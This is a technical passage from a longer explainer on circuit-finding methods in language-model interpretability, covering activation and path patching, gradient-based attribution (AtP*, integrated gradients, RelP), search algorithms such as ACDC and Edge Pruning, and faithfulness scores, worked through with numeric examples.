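The two tests agree for the head in the first example. Inserting its counterfactual value lowers the score from 10 to 2, and restoring its normal value raises the score from 2 to 10. The tests don't always agree, however. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising either word, the head, or the neuron breaks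 the completion. Only denoising the neuron restores it, because denoising the head still leaves "Peace" missing.

The neuron passes the sufficiency test because its normal value contains the result of everything that came before it. Sufficiency is therefore easy to satisfy late in a network, where a single value may summarise many earlier steps. Passing the test also doesn't rule out other parts that would work equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises studies that find a set of components whose replacement changes the behaviour and then call the set "the" mechanism. It recommends testing both directions as a practical step towards a better-supported claim. Even then, noising can miss a part if another part compensates for it.

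The results of both tests also depend on the choice of counterfactual. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find parts that distinguish the two people, but not parts that make the answer a country, since those do the same thing in both runs. So the counterfactual is effectively part of the slicing criterion, along with the normal input and the output of interest.

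Different small changes to the names in the sentence about Mary and John isolate different information. These variants are adapted from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Names, in order | Right answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (original) | Mary | |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | The answer's position |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer and its position |
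| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |

They advise making narrow changes when exploring what a part does and, when checking a proposed circuit, varying everything it is supposed to handle.

Causal tracing, an early form of patching, does not require a second prompt. It adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores individual parts of the computation to see which ones bring back the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original study used, a model may recover the answer without any restoration.

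Li and Janson replaced the noisy vectors with optimal constants in GPT-2 XL. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% normally, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constants. With the constants, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was lower with the constants (1.7%) than with noise (7.0%).

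The constants give a sharper picture of where the model retrieves the fact, but the peak is higher partly because Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each part they restored, choosing the one that made restoring that part work best. This training is less able to explain the lower recovery in the middle layers, which suggests that noise had made some unimportant layers look useful.

### Path patching

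Patching a head changes the input to every later component that reads from it. Path patching lets the change reach only one of those components. Unlike ordinary patching, it can show whether one part affects the output directly or through another part.

In the first example, the score was twice the head's output. The head might contribute directly with a weight of 2, or it might contribute with a weight of 1 directly and a weight of 1 through a later component, B, that copies its output. Inserting the counterfactual value of 1 lowers the score by 8 in both cases.

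To test the route through B, the researcher first runs the normal input with the head set to 1 and the other relevant components frozen at their normal values, and records what B computes. The researcher then runs the same input with the head at its normal value of 5 and only B set to its recorded value. If B copies the head, the score falls from 10 to 6, an effect of 4, and the direct route accounts for the other 4. If the head affects the score only directly, the score stays at 10.

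The effects add up here because the network adds the two contributions, but they don't always. If the score were the head's output multiplied by B's copy of it, the normal score would be 25. Patching either route alone would lower it by 20, but patching both would lower it by 24 rather than 40, so a path's effect isn't a share of a fixed total.

The direction of patching also matters for paths. In the circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", restoring two connections is enough to recover the answer: the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron. A researcher who instead noises everything outside the circuit has to leave both of those connections intact, along with the one from the head to the neuron. Denoising can therefore succeed with only a cross-section of the circuit, while noising everything outside the circuit tests all of it.

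Testing each of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small separately takes many runs, so researchers often estimate each edge's effect from gradients instead.

### Ablation and patching as interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these methods in one mathematical language. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others, so a neural network is a causal model. An intervention replaces one or more of these rules. Zero and mean ablation replace a rule with a constant. An interchange intervention, which is what most researchers mean by activation patching, runs the model on a base input but fixes some variables at the values they would have on a source input. Path patching is a recursive interchange intervention, because the value it inserts comes from a run that already contained an intervention.

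The same language makes the two directions of patching precise. Let $x$ be the normal input, $x'$ the counterfactual input and $Z$ the part under study. Geiger and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{indirect} = m(x;\, Z \leftarrow Z(x')) - m(x)$$

$$\mathrm{direct} = m(x';\, Z \leftarrow Z(x)) - m(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the part's value on $x$. The indirect effect is the change that passes through $Z$, and it comes from the noising run. (Its sign is the reverse of the effect in the ablation formula.) The direct effect is the change that reaches the output without passing through $Z$, and it comes from the denoising run. If restoring $Z$ brings the normal output back completely, the direct effect is zero.

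An ablation can show whether a network uses a part, but not how the network uses it. Geiger and colleagues test claims about how by making the same interventions on the network and on a simple algorithm, then comparing the effects. In their main example, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

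Suppose the base input has two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The researcher takes a source input whose second pair does match, and copies over the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold the result for that pair. The algorithm's answer is now "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

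Activation patching works only if the researcher copies the activations that hold the relevant information. That information may be in a pattern spread across many neurons that also hold other information, rather than in particular neurons. A distributed interchange intervention therefore re-expresses the activations along new axes, then replaces the values on some of those axes. Researchers disagree about what a successful intervention of this kind shows.

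### Patching a direction

The simplest version patches along a single direction. If $h$ is the activation vector in the run being changed, $h'$ the vector from the other run, and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h_{\mathrm{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can work by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. They give a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

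$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first hidden value, $h_1$, changes with the input but has no connection to the output. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only $h_3$ carries information from the input to the output. If we run the network on 1 and patch the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ with its value from a run on 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in a run on 5, although the patch does not change $h_3$. Along the patched direction, the two runs differ only in $h_1$, and the patch transfers half of that difference to $h_2$.

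Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. The heads that pick "Mary" rely on a signal about whether the repeated name comes first or second. Patching in that signal from a sentence with the first two names swapped should therefore make the model answer "John". They used distributed alignment search to learn the most effective direction to patch. They applied it to the MLP block in layer 8 (counting from 0), where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task, and to the residual stream after it.

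| What they patched | Reduction in the gap between the names' logits | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halved the gap, while patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, slightly widened it. The block has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the block's output. Disconnected directions like $h_1$ can lie in those dimensions. Makelov and colleagues also describe the result as two effects that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. They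 find it implausible that a network would store the same information in such cancelling pairs in every MLP block between two communicating components, and they call at least some of these results illusions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which they helped develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object to the test for an illusion, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. In the three-value network, they apply this test to $h_3$, the value that carries the signal. The remaining part of the direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

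This calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives the full effect of 5. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the supposedly illusory direction, which otherwise retains 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for $h_3$. So the test doesn't single out the illusion in this network with or without rescaling, partly because the example has only one output number. The example also doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP in GPT-2 small had so little effect.

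Wu and colleagues' reply argues more broadly that a network's activations vary in whatever directions its inputs produce, and that there is no reason to expect those directions to exclude the ones that later weights ignore. They regard Makelov and colleagues' finding as a fact about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in their small network are artificial, since rotating the axes makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that a transformer is different because such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

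Wu and colleagues also consider flipping 4.2% of answers a failure to find any structure. They point out that a large relative reduction in the logit gap can have very little effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. That warning is fair, but GPT-2 small is rarely so close to a tie. Reducing its average gap by 46.7% would leave the right name six to seven times as probable as the wrong one, down from more than 30 times. Makelov and colleagues note that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three such shifts together would change the answer.

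The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues looked for similar directions in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. They learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted this way may only insert the other answer and would probably fail on new facts.

The two groups largely agree about where the position signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, patching the learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 gave the intended answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP. Most of the signal entered through that layer's attention heads. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), whose abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions".

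They still disagree about whether a route counts as part of the computation if it has an effect only when someone sets its value artificially. Patching the whole MLP seems the better guide to what shapes the output on ordinary inputs, and it gives no reason to keep the block. Patching only the learned direction would have led a researcher to put the block back in. A researcher who finds a promising direction can guard against this by also patching the whole component and by testing the direction on inputs not used to learn it.

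## Estimating importance with gradients

Activation patching takes a separate run of the network for every part it tests. Testing each of GPT-2 small's heads at each of the 14 tokens in the sentence about Mary and John takes 2,016 runs, which is manageable. The number becomes unmanageable for small parts of large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, processes a text of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many texts multiplies the number of runs further.

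Researchers often use gradients to estimate the results of patching. The gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation contains one slope for each number in the activation. Each slope is the rate at which the measure changes as that number changes.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

For a small enough step, a smooth function changes by roughly the size of the step times the slope. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applies it to patching by treating the counterfactual value as a small step away from the normal one:

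$$m(x;\, A \leftarrow A(x')) - m(x) \;\approx\; \big(A(x') - A(x)\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\right|_{x}$$

As before, $m$ is the output measure, $x$ the normal input, $x'$ the counterfactual input and $A$ the part. The left side is the change that patching would measure, and the right side is the part's attribution score, which is the sum of the changes in the part's numbers, each multiplied by its slope. The procedure has three steps.

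1. Run the normal input and save every activation.
2. Run the counterfactual input and save every activation.
3. Run a backward pass on the normal input to get the gradient at every activation.

The backward pass is the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights. It starts from the output measure and works back one layer at a time, so a single pass computes the slopes for every part. It takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Patching every head at every token of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 runs, while attribution patching would take the equivalent of four, which Nanda describes as a 30,000-fold speedup. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) still presents the method in this form.

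The earlier head's output counts double toward the score and falls from 5 to 1 on the counterfactual. The slope is therefore 2, and the estimate is (1 − 5) × 2 = −8. This matches the patching result exactly because the score is a linear function of the head's output.

The edge version, edge attribution patching or EAP, relies on the additive residual stream. Patching only the edge from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ changes the input to $v$ by $u(x') - u(x)$, so the edge's score is

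$$\big(u(x') - u(x)\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{input}_v}\right|_{x}$$

The same three passes supply both factors for every edge. Scoring all 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small then takes only multiplication and addition.

Attributions that are accurate for individual routes can be inaccurate when added together. In the earlier example, where the score multiplies a head's output by a later component's copy of it, EAP correctly estimates that patching either route alone changes the score by −20. The head's attribution is the sum, −40, but patching the head changes the score by only −24. The estimate is off because the gradient leaves out the interaction between the routes.

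### Large changes and rescaling

Nanda compared the estimates with true patching on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They were accurate for the outputs of single heads and for most layers, but inaccurate for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP block. That block seems to act as an extension of the table that assigns each token its vector. There are only about 50,000 tokens, and the points on a straight line between two tokens' vectors need not be meaningful.

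The trouble with the residual stream comes largely from the rescaling at each layer, which gives every vector the same size. Lengthening a vector doesn't change the rescaled result, so the gradient in the vector's own direction is zero. Suppose the residual vector is (1, 0) on the normal input and (0, 1) on the counterfactual, and the measure is the first number minus the second after rescaling to length 1. Patching changes the measure from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The gradient estimate is only −1, because it includes the effect of increasing the second number but not of reducing the first. Nanda suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant, which gives −2 in this example.

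A small patch, such as one head's output, usually points in a different direction from the rest of the vector, so the error is smaller. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues measured how large the error can become for whole blocks, using 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation between attribution patching and true patching was only 0.006. One or two blocks with very wrong scores may partly explain this, since a few extreme values can dominate a correlation.

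### Saturation and integrated gradients

An estimate can also fail because the gradient is zero where the researcher measures it. Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, the smaller of $a$ and 1, and the part's value $a$ is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the function is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated effect is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. A researcher who relied on this estimate would exclude the only part that affects the output.

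The solution is to average the slope over the whole path instead of measuring it at one end. Between 0 and 1 the slope is 1, and between 1 and 3 it is 0, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 recovers the true effect of 1. This method is called integrated gradients:

$$\big(A(x') - A(x)\big) \cdot \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}\right|_{A \,=\, A(x) + t\,(A(x') - A(x))} dt$$

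If only $A$ and whatever depends on it change, the result exactly equals the effect of patching, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average the slopes at a few points. With five evenly spaced points, at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, two slopes are 1 and the estimate is 1.2. With ten points, the estimate is 0.9.

Doing this separately for every part would take about as much computation as patching. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), describes two versions of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) that need less. The first gradually changes the input from the counterfactual to the normal text by blending their token vectors, then averages the gradients across the blends. The computation it needs grows with the number of blends, usually five. The second blends internal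 activations one layer at a time, so its computation also grows with the number of layers. For a 12-layer model, it needs roughly 12 times as much computation as the first.

Blending the input doesn't guarantee an exact estimate, because internal activations don't move in a straight line when the input does. For example, if $a = 3s^2$ and the input $s$ moves steadily from 0 to 1, $a$ stays below 1 for 58% of the path. The estimate is then 3 × 0.58, or about 1.7, instead of 1.

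Because this method moves every part at once, its scores can differ from the effect of patching one part alone. Take an output of $\min(a + b, 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on the normal input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching either one alone has no effect, since the other still keeps the output at 1. When both move together, each has a slope of 1 for half of the path and gets a score of 0.5. That is wrong as an estimate of patching one part, but it is probably more useful for deciding which parts to keep. This may be one reason why exact patching of single edges didn't always lead to the best circuits in Mueller and colleagues' tests, although they also ran it on fewer examples.

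### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching scores some parts far too low. Their method, AtP*, has a correction for each.

The first cause is saturation inside attention heads. A head sets its attention weights by comparing a query vector, computed at the current token, with a key vector from each token it can attend to. A function called softmax converts the results into weights between 0 and 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its token follows an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ depends on how well the key matches the query. When $z$ is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. If the counterfactual lowers $z$ to 0, the weight falls by 0.498 to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015.

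AtP* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights, this recomputation accounted for most of the improvement in the scores of attention parts on a prompt about which country a city is in.

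The second cause is cancellation. A part may affect the output both directly and through a later layer, with nearly opposite results. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, so a 10% error in the indirect effect produces a 90% error in the total.

The correction, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the part's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. These add up to 11, and dividing by 11 gives 1. The part no longer looks negligible,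 though the result matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers in this example.

GradDrop most improved the estimates for three neurons in Pythia-12B. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop takes a lot of computation because it adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results. It also helps less when researchers average over many pairs of inputs, since effects that nearly cancel on one pair usually don't on the next. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

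Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They counted the forward passes needed to find the parts with the largest true effects by patching parts in order of their estimated scores. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching parts in groups, and AtP* generally did better still. It also worked almost as well on two unrelated passages of text as on carefully matched prompts. The tests measured how well the scores ranked the parts, but not how close the scores were to the true effects.

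### Relevance patching

Another solution is to replace the gradient itself. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer. Most of the rules *RelP* uses for transformers treat part of a nonlinear operation as a constant. One rule holds the rescaling factor fixed, as Nanda suggested. Another applies to the function inside many MLP neurons, which multiplies a number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the number. The rule holds that factor at its value on the normal input.

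The same trick works on $\min(a, 1)$. At $a = 3$ the output is 1, which is $a$ times 1/3. If we hold the 1/3 fixed, we can estimate the effect of setting $a$ to 0 with a single backward pass. The estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. But this method isn't always better than using the gradient.

| Normal $a$ | Counterfactual $a$ | True change | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Fixed factor |
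|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The fixed factor works best when the counterfactual value is close to zero. In the last row, both approximations overestimate the effect because they don't account for the function flattening out. Nanda considers overestimates much less harmful than underestimates, since a researcher can patch the highest-scoring parts to check them but will normally ignore the rest.

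RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of true patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better than attribution patching across the eight models that Jafari and colleagues tested, which had between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The gains were largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. In a separate test on verb agreement in Pythia-70M, circuits chosen with RelP were about as faithful as those chosen with ten-step integrated gradients.

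The improvement for attention outputs was smaller. One of RelP's rules treats attention weights as constants, so, like a thin slice, it ignores how those weights are computed. Applied strictly, the rule gives a score of zero to any component that affects the answer only by changing where a later head attends, and several heads in the Mary and John task work largely this way. RelP also needs suitable rules for each type of model, whereas gradients can be computed for any network.

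Two methods that agree well with patching on one task can still disagree with each other on other tasks. Li and Subramani scored the same examples with EAP-IG and RelP, using five models and six tasks, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two sets of scores. For each method and task, they then built a circuit from the heads and MLP blocks that scored in the top tenth on at least half of the examples. Of all the components in either method's circuit for the same task, just 23% were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. So in these models, the choice of scoring method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani didn't compare either method's scores with exact patching, so their results don't show which method was closer to it.

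### Variation across inputs

A part's importance score also changes from one input to the next, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that this happens even with exact patching, which doesn't use gradients. The exact measurements cover only GPT-2 small on two tasks, the one about Mary and John and the one about years, because covering more would have taken too much computation. The evidence for other models comes from approximate scores.

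Variation matters more when researchers select a circuit than when they report averages with error bars, because a circuit either includes a part or doesn't. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and each effect varies across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 inputs, each average has a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge has the higher measured average in about a quarter of samples. A researcher who could include only one of the two would then choose the wrong edge. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* argues that any method that averages scores over a limited dataset and then selects the top ones can amplify small fluctuations in this way. It also says that a stable core might remain if stronger edges counted for more in the comparison.

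Consistency across examples also depends on the size of the units. Li and Subramani's finding that heads and blocks recur across examples of a task, while neurons mostly don't, also holds with RelP, where the median share of recurring units was 78.4% for heads and blocks and 4.5% for neurons. Heads and blocks look less consistent under a stricter standard. With EAP-IG, an average of 38.5% of the components selected for one example were also selected for every other example. The inconsistency could come from noisy scores or from the network using different neurons for different sentences.

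Averaging over inputs can hide a part entirely. A head that raises the measure by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of 0. Kramár and colleagues avoid this in their estimates by averaging absolute values. That doesn't help with parts that matter only rarely, such as one that responds to a single name, and they saw a few of these. If such a part has an effect of 5 on one sentence in a hundred and 0 on the others, its average is 0.05, and it will probably fall below any threshold.

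### What a low score supports

A low attribution score supports a weaker rule for excluding a part than the one in program slicing. It means that changing the part alone, near the states tested, has a small estimated effect. Even a score of exactly zero doesn't show that the output is independent of the part. For example, $\min(a, 1)$ has a gradient of zero when $a > 1$, but its value changes if $a$ drops below 1. In EAP-IG, the part isn't changed entirely alone, because the other parts change too, but only along the path between the two chosen inputs.

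Patching the parts with the highest scores corrects overestimates but misses important parts with low scores. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose checking the parts that a researcher is about to exclude by patching many random subsets of them. For each part, the check compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the true effect of any part outside, for example, the top 1,024.

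This limit assumes that the effects of patching several parts roughly add up. If the parts interact, the error in each part's estimate depends on its interactions with the others and on the size of each subset. The limit also applies to one part at a time, so many excluded parts with small effects can still have a large combined effect.

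## Searching for a circuit

Importance scores vary by degree, but an edge is either in a circuit or not, so researchers need a way to choose which edges to keep. They can remove edges one at a time and check the output after each removal, keep the edges with the highest scores, or train a mask over all the edges at once. With any of these methods, an edge outside the circuit still carries a value, usually the one it has on a counterfactual input.

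### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole computational graph and works backwards from the output. At each component it tests the incoming edges in turn. It replaces an edge's value with the counterfactual one, runs the network and compares the output probabilities with the full model's. The comparison uses the KL divergence,

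$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ is the full model's probability for the next word $w$ and $q(w)$ is the reduced model's. It is 0 when the two agree exactly. If $G$ is the full graph and $H$ is what remains of it so far, ACDC drops edge $e$ when

$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

with both divergences averaged over the prompts. The edge is then gone for good, and all later tests run without it, so small rises can add up.

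The order of the tests can change the result. Suppose a network has two attention heads, A and B, which both read the input and feed the output, making four edges. The network chooses between two answers and normally gives the right one a probability of 0.9. This probability falls to 0.88 if only A's normal value reaches the output, 0.8 if only B's does, and 0.5 if neither does. The divergences from the full model are 0.002, 0.037 and 0.368, respectively. We set $\tau$ to 0.05.

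| Step | Testing A first | Rise | Decision | Testing B first | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → output | 0.037 | Drop | B → output | 0.002 | Drop |
| 2 | B → output | 0.331 | Keep | A → output | 0.366 | Keep |
| 3 | input → A | 0 | Drop | input → B | 0 | Drop |
| 4 | input → B | 0.331 | Keep | input → A | 0.366 | Keep |

The two circuits have two edges each but share none, and the one through B is worse. A threshold of 0.01 would give the circuit through A in either order. Changing the threshold wouldn't help if the heads were perfectly interchangeable, because the search would then remove the first one it tested at any threshold.

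Conmy and colleagues test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. If A and B were heads 7 and 3 of the same layer, ACDC would find the worse circuit purely because of the numbering. They report that the order affected their results in one case.

ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has a few "negative" heads that lower the score of the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC preserve the gap between the names' logits, it didn't recover these heads. When they used the KL divergence instead, it recovered them, but only at very small thresholds. They judged the results partly by comparing them with circuits found by hand, but they warn that those circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

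### Keeping the highest scores

Many researchers instead compute attribution scores for all the edges at once and keep the top $k$. In the four-edge network, removing either of A's edges alone raises the divergence by 0.037, and removing either of B's raises it by 0.002, so the top two edges form the path through A. The order of testing no longer matters. But if the heads were perfectly interchangeable, all four edges would score 0, and the ranking would give no reason to keep either path, whereas ACDC would keep one of them.

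The highest-scoring edges may not form a connected circuit, because an edge can score highly but lead into a component whose outgoing edges all scored too low to be kept. A common remedy is a greedy search that starts at the output, adds the highest-scoring edges into components it has already selected, and finally discards anything left unconnected.

Greedy choices can miss a better combination. Suppose there is room for two edges, A → output scores 5, B → output scores 4, input → A scores 1 and input → B scores 6. A search that takes A → output first can complete a path only with input → A, for a total of 6, while the path through B has a total of 10. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, treat the selection as an integer linear program instead:

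$$\max \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k$$

Here $a_e$ is the edge's score, and $x_e$ is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if not. Further constraints require every selected component to have at least one selected edge in and, unless it is the output, one out. (The input needs only an edge out.)

This method found circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy search did, but they were only slightly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. They also found that the scores of 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small changed sign across ten samples of Mary and John sentences, so each of these edges appeared to help on some samples and hurt on others.

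### Learning a mask over all the edges

A score for one edge doesn't depend on which other edges the circuit will include. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, choose all the edges together. They freeze the network's weights and give the edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then receives

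$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, y'_j \big)$$

where $y_j$ is what component $j$ computes in the masked run and $y'_j$ is its value on the counterfactual input. A mask value of 1 leaves the edge alone, 0 replaces it, and anything in between blends the two. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty pushes the number of edges towards a target. The training favours values near 0 or 1, and a final cutoff such as 0.5 turns the mask into a circuit.

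In the four-edge network, lowering B's mask values would make it more important to keep A's edges. Training can therefore keep one of two interchangeable heads without testing them in a fixed order, though which one it keeps may depend on the mask's starting values.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They used 30 sentence templates, with separate prompts for finding and testing the circuits. Each circuit had about 3.4% of the model's edges, and each search ran on one H100 graphics processor.

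| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Not run | |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The paper emphasises that Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of ACDC's circuit with 2.65 times fewer edges, keeping 1.2% of them instead of 3.2%. However, neither circuit may have been very faithful. Picking one of the two names at random gives a divergence of about 0.69, and ACDC's circuit of nearly the same size in the table is worse than that. The 0.25 figure at equal size is probably more useful. The methods were closer on simpler tasks, such as a version with a single template.

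Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from known programs. One program computes the fraction of x's so far in a list, and the other reverses a list. This shows that Edge Pruning can find a clear circuit when one exists, but not that it is better than ACDC, which also recovered both circuits perfectly. Both methods used zero ablation. ACDC did poorly on the same two models when Conmy and colleagues used counterfactual values instead.

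In their largest test, in 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 processors to run Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True", either after an instruction or after three worked examples.

| Edges kept | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
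| 1,041, found with the instruction | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| 1,464, found with worked examples | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| 653, shared by both circuits | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The overlap suggests that the model uses much the same mechanism in both settings. With the instruction, the first circuit's accuracy was similar to the full model's, but the two gave different answers on 10% of the expressions. Assuming both always answered true or false, the model alone was right on about 6.4% of the expressions and the circuit alone on about 3.6%.

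### The faithfulness score

KL divergence has no natural upper limit and is hard to compare between tasks. Many researchers use a normalised faithfulness score instead:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge ablated, and $m$ is the output measure. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model on $m$ and 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model.

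Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 3.5 logits above "John". The counterfactual sentence swaps the names, so the fully ablated model scores "Mary" 3.5 logits below "John". A circuit with a gap of 2.1 has a faithfulness of (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8. A circuit with a gap of 0, which favors neither name, gets 0.5. If the counterfactual had contained neither name and the fully ablated gap had been 0, the same two gaps would have given scores of 0.6 and 0. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which counterfactual was used.

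The score can also exceed 1. A circuit with a gap of 4.9 has a faithfulness of 1.2, perhaps because the search left out the negative heads. Whether that counts as success depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the parts that help with a task may want it as high as possible, while someone trying to explain the model wants it to be 1. (Whether even a score of 1 shows that the circuit is the right explanation is a separate problem.)

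### The MIB benchmark

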